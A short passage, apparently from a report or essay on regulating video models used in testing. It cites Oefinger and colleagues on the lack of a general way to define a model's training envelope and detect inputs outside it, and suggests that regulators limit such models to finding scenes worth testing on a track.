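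A developer using a video model would have most trouble with the first of these. According to Oefinger and colleagues, no general procedure yet exists for defining a model's training envelope and reliably detecting inputs outside it. A regulator could still require an answer and, until the developer has one, accept the model only for finding scenes worth testing on a track.
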